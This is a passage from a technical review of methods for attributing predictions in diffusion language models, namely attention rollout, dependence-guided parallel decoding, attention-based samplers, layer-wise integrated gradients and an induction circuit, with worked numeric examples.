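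However, the experiment averaged attention, whereas rollout multiplies attention matrices across layers. Suppose every layer's attention followed the graph perfectly, with each position attending evenly to itself and its linked partners. A rollout over eight layers at λ = ½ would still rank all 12 linked pairs above the 24 others, although the unlinked pairs would score about a quarter as much as the linked ones instead of zero. With unlimited layers, the score would depend only on how many partners each position has, and the AUC would fall to 0.71. Multiplication therefore does little harm at the depth of these small models, but it could do much more in deeper models such as LLaDA and Dream.

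The graph is also easier to learn than the dependencies in language, because it is the same in every sequence, while the links between positions in text change from sentence to sentence. The AUC was already 0.92 with all nine positions masked, when the models could not see any values, so they had learned which positions belong together.

This graph and the reveal test of Sahin and colleagues also measure different things. While all nine positions are masked, revealing X₁ doesn't change the correct prediction for X₂ or, because X₂ is unknown, for Y₁. Each is still equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. No single reveal changes any other prediction, so a perfect model would show zero effect for all 36 pairs. Yet filling in X₁, X₂ and Y₁ together would break the rule two times out of three. A test that reveals one token at a time would miss these links, which final-layer attention can pick out.

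DAPD averages attention over the last 30 percent of layers and decodes positions in parallel when the attention between them is weak. When LLaDA answered five unrelated trivia questions in one response, this cut the average number of steps from 256 to 66, while accuracy fell from 52.6 to 52.1 percent. The result supports using attention from upper layers to guide parallel decoding, but it doesn't show which words in a question determined the answer.

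### Learning to predict dependence

Ringel, Ali and Romano (2026), in *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, train a small network to predict the effect of a reveal instead of reading it from attention. Their method, DEMASK, defines the dependence of position i on position j as

Dᵢⱼ = average over possible words at j of TV(prediction at i before, prediction at i after)

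Total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If revealing a word changes a prediction from 50 percent "Paris" and 50 percent "London" to 90 percent "Paris" and 10 percent "London", the distance is 0.4.

The training data came from 100,000 responses, each partly masked at random five times, and Dream was run once for every masked token revealed. The predictor learned to estimate all the distances from the vectors that Dream's final layer produces in a single run. It compares a query vector from one position with a key vector from the other, much like an attention head trained to measure dependence.

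When decoding, DEMASK starts with the leftmost masked position and keeps adding the confident prediction that depends least on those already chosen, until the total dependence reaches a limit. Ringel and colleagues prove that this total bounds the error from filling those positions at once, provided that revealing several tokens together never has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The sums in the DAPD experiment violate this condition, because X₁ and X₂ together determine Y₁ but neither has any effect alone. In ordinary responses, Ringel and colleagues found violations in fewer than 6 percent of cases, but they drew the sets of tokens at random, so many sets probably contained largely unrelated words.

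On Dream, DEMASK ran 1.7 to 2.2 times as fast as filling in one token at a time. Its average accuracy on the three benchmarks not used for tuning was 53.3 percent, compared with 51.8. The comparison didn't include an attention-based method, so it doesn't show whether the trained predictor is better than attention, which needs no training. But the predictor's training data would be well suited to testing rollout, because they contain measured effects for pairs of masked positions in about 500,000 partly masked texts.

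### Attention sums and decoding order

Some samplers use sums of attention that resemble rollout's column scores, which *d²Cache* uses to choose tokens to refresh. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Attention-Based Sampler for Diffusion Language Models* that a model should first fill in the masked tokens that receive the most attention. Their proof is for a one-layer transformer and uses the same upper limit for the change in every value vector, so only the attention weights affect the order, as in rollout. They derive this order from an approximate bound on the probability of the text, not from a measurement of what each token influences.

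In *Beyond Fully Random Masking*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that tokens that attended more to already filled-in words in Dream's final layer were less likely to lose probability later. This is a correlation, and timing could explain part of it, because a token filled in late has more visible words to attend to and fewer remaining steps in which its probability could fall. They also changed the decoding order to choose the token with the most attention to visible words from among predictions with over 90 percent confidence. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 13.8 to 16.2 percent for responses of 256 tokens. The result supports using the attention score to order tokens, which is different from using it to explain a prediction.

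### Integrated gradients for each layer and step

The methods so far concern masked tokens. Diffusion layer integrated gradients (DLIG), from Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, instead estimates how the prompt influences the answer. For one layer and one denoising step, it works as follows:

1. Let F be the total log-probability that the model gives to the answer tokens it has filled in so far.
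2. Record the layer's vectors a with the prompt present, and a′ with every prompt token masked. Keep the answer tokens the same in both runs.
3. Move from a′ to a in small equal steps, and average the gradient of F along the way.
4. Multiply the average gradient by a − a′, entry by entry, and add up the results at each position.

As a formula, this is

DLIG = (a − a′) × ∫₀¹ ∇F(a′ + s(a − a′)) ds

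The scores for all positions add up to the change in F. If masking the prompt lowers the log-probability from −2 to −9, the scores sum to 7. A negative score means that a position makes the answer less likely. The gradients also reflect value vectors, feed-forward networks and changes in attention weights above the chosen layer.

Aswal and Hudelot applied DLIG to DiffuGPT-M, a model with 355 million parameters and 24 layers, on three tasks. The first task was to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and the model answered "yes" too often. The average depth at which answers drew on the prompt was almost identical for "yes" and "no", at 7.02 and 7.01 layers, although Aswal and Hudelot had suspected a difference. The second task was to follow chains of invented facts such as "Every yerpus is a zumpus". The share of positive support that went to facts on the correct chain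 was 15 percentage points higher than their share of the tokens when the answer was right, and 14 points higher when it was wrong. The third task was to fill in the middle sentence of a story, and the model drew slightly more on the sentences before the gap than on those after it.

They did not check these scores by altering the facts or sentences, and they describe the results as hypotheses for such tests. They also did not compare DLIG with attention or rollout. The numerical accuracy is uncertain too, because the experiments used only 12 steps between a′ and a, while the published check used 1,000 and found errors of up to 0.8 percent. If the error is inversely proportional to the number of steps, the worst case in the check would have had an error of roughly 66 percent with 12 steps.

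DLIG shares two limits with older methods. Like raw attention, it scores positions whose vectors, above the lowest layers, already mix several tokens. Like rollout at a single step, it misses the influence that a prompt word had through tokens filled in earlier, because DLIG keeps the answer tokens fixed.

### Rollout on a circuit with a known route

In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) worked out the route information takes through several layers of small, attention-only masked diffusion models. The models perform induction, which means filling a gap in a passage by using an earlier or later copy of it. Given "X A Y" in one place and "X [MASK] Y" in another, the model should fill in A.

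In the first layer, one head writes the identity of the previous token into each position, and another writes that of the next token. The masked position and the position of A then both contain the information that their neighbors are X and Y. In the second layer, a few induction heads use this match to direct attention from the mask to A, then copy A's identity. Catruna and Radoi confirmed this route by replacing each head's output with its average on unrelated sequences. They used an induction score, which measures how much the matching passage raises the log-probability of the right token. In one two-layer model, removing either of the main first-layer heads lowered the score from 3.6 to about 1.5.

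To see what rollout would do, take a simplified version with 512 tokens and 16 heads per layer. One first-layer head attends only to the previous token and one only to the next. Four second-layer heads give A 40 percent of their attention, which is within the range Catruna and Radoi measured. All remaining attention is spread evenly. At λ = ½, the row of R for the masked position is:

| Token | What it does | Rollout weight |
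|---|---|---|
| The mask itself | Marks the gap | 0.251 |
| A | Supplies the answer | 0.026 |
| X and Y beside the mask | Direct attention to A | 0.017 each |
| X and Y beside A | Direct attention to A | 0.003 each |
| Any other token | Nothing specific | 0.001 |

Apart from the mask, rollout ranks the relevant tokens above all others and puts A first. Last-layer attention would also find A, but it would give X and Y no more weight than an unrelated token. Multiplying the layers' attention matrices helps in this model, which has two layers and no attention sink. In a model with dozens of layers, the rows of the product would become more alike and sinks could move between denoising steps, which could easily hide the pattern.

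However, the weights for X and Y are right for the wrong reason. Rollout bases them on the content that these tokens pass towards the mask, but the tokens mainly affect the answer by determining where the induction heads attend. Changing X beside the mask or X beside A breaks the same match, so the two changes should have similar effects on the answer, but rollout gives the X beside the mask about six times as much weight as the X beside A.

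Catruna and Radoi also built prompts where the two tokens beside the mask point to different answers. One passage, "X A Q", matches only the token to the left of the mask, and another, "J B Y", matches only the token to its right. The models gave A and B nearly equal probability. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards B, and removing the next-token head shifted it towards A. The Y beside the mask therefore raises the probability of B and lowers that of A, but rollout gives Y the same positive score for both answers.

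Their models' predictions also depend on how much of the whole text is masked. Adding masks far from the gap, with the nearby words unchanged, made the prediction less certain. Any test that masks tokens may therefore measure the effect of the larger number of masks as well as that of the missing words. DLIG's baseline masks the entire prompt, so if DiffuGPT-M's predictions also depend on the number of masks, part of the effect that DLIG divides among the prompt's words is unrelated to their content. Replacing words with other words, as Jin and colleagues did, would avoid this problem in a test of rollout.
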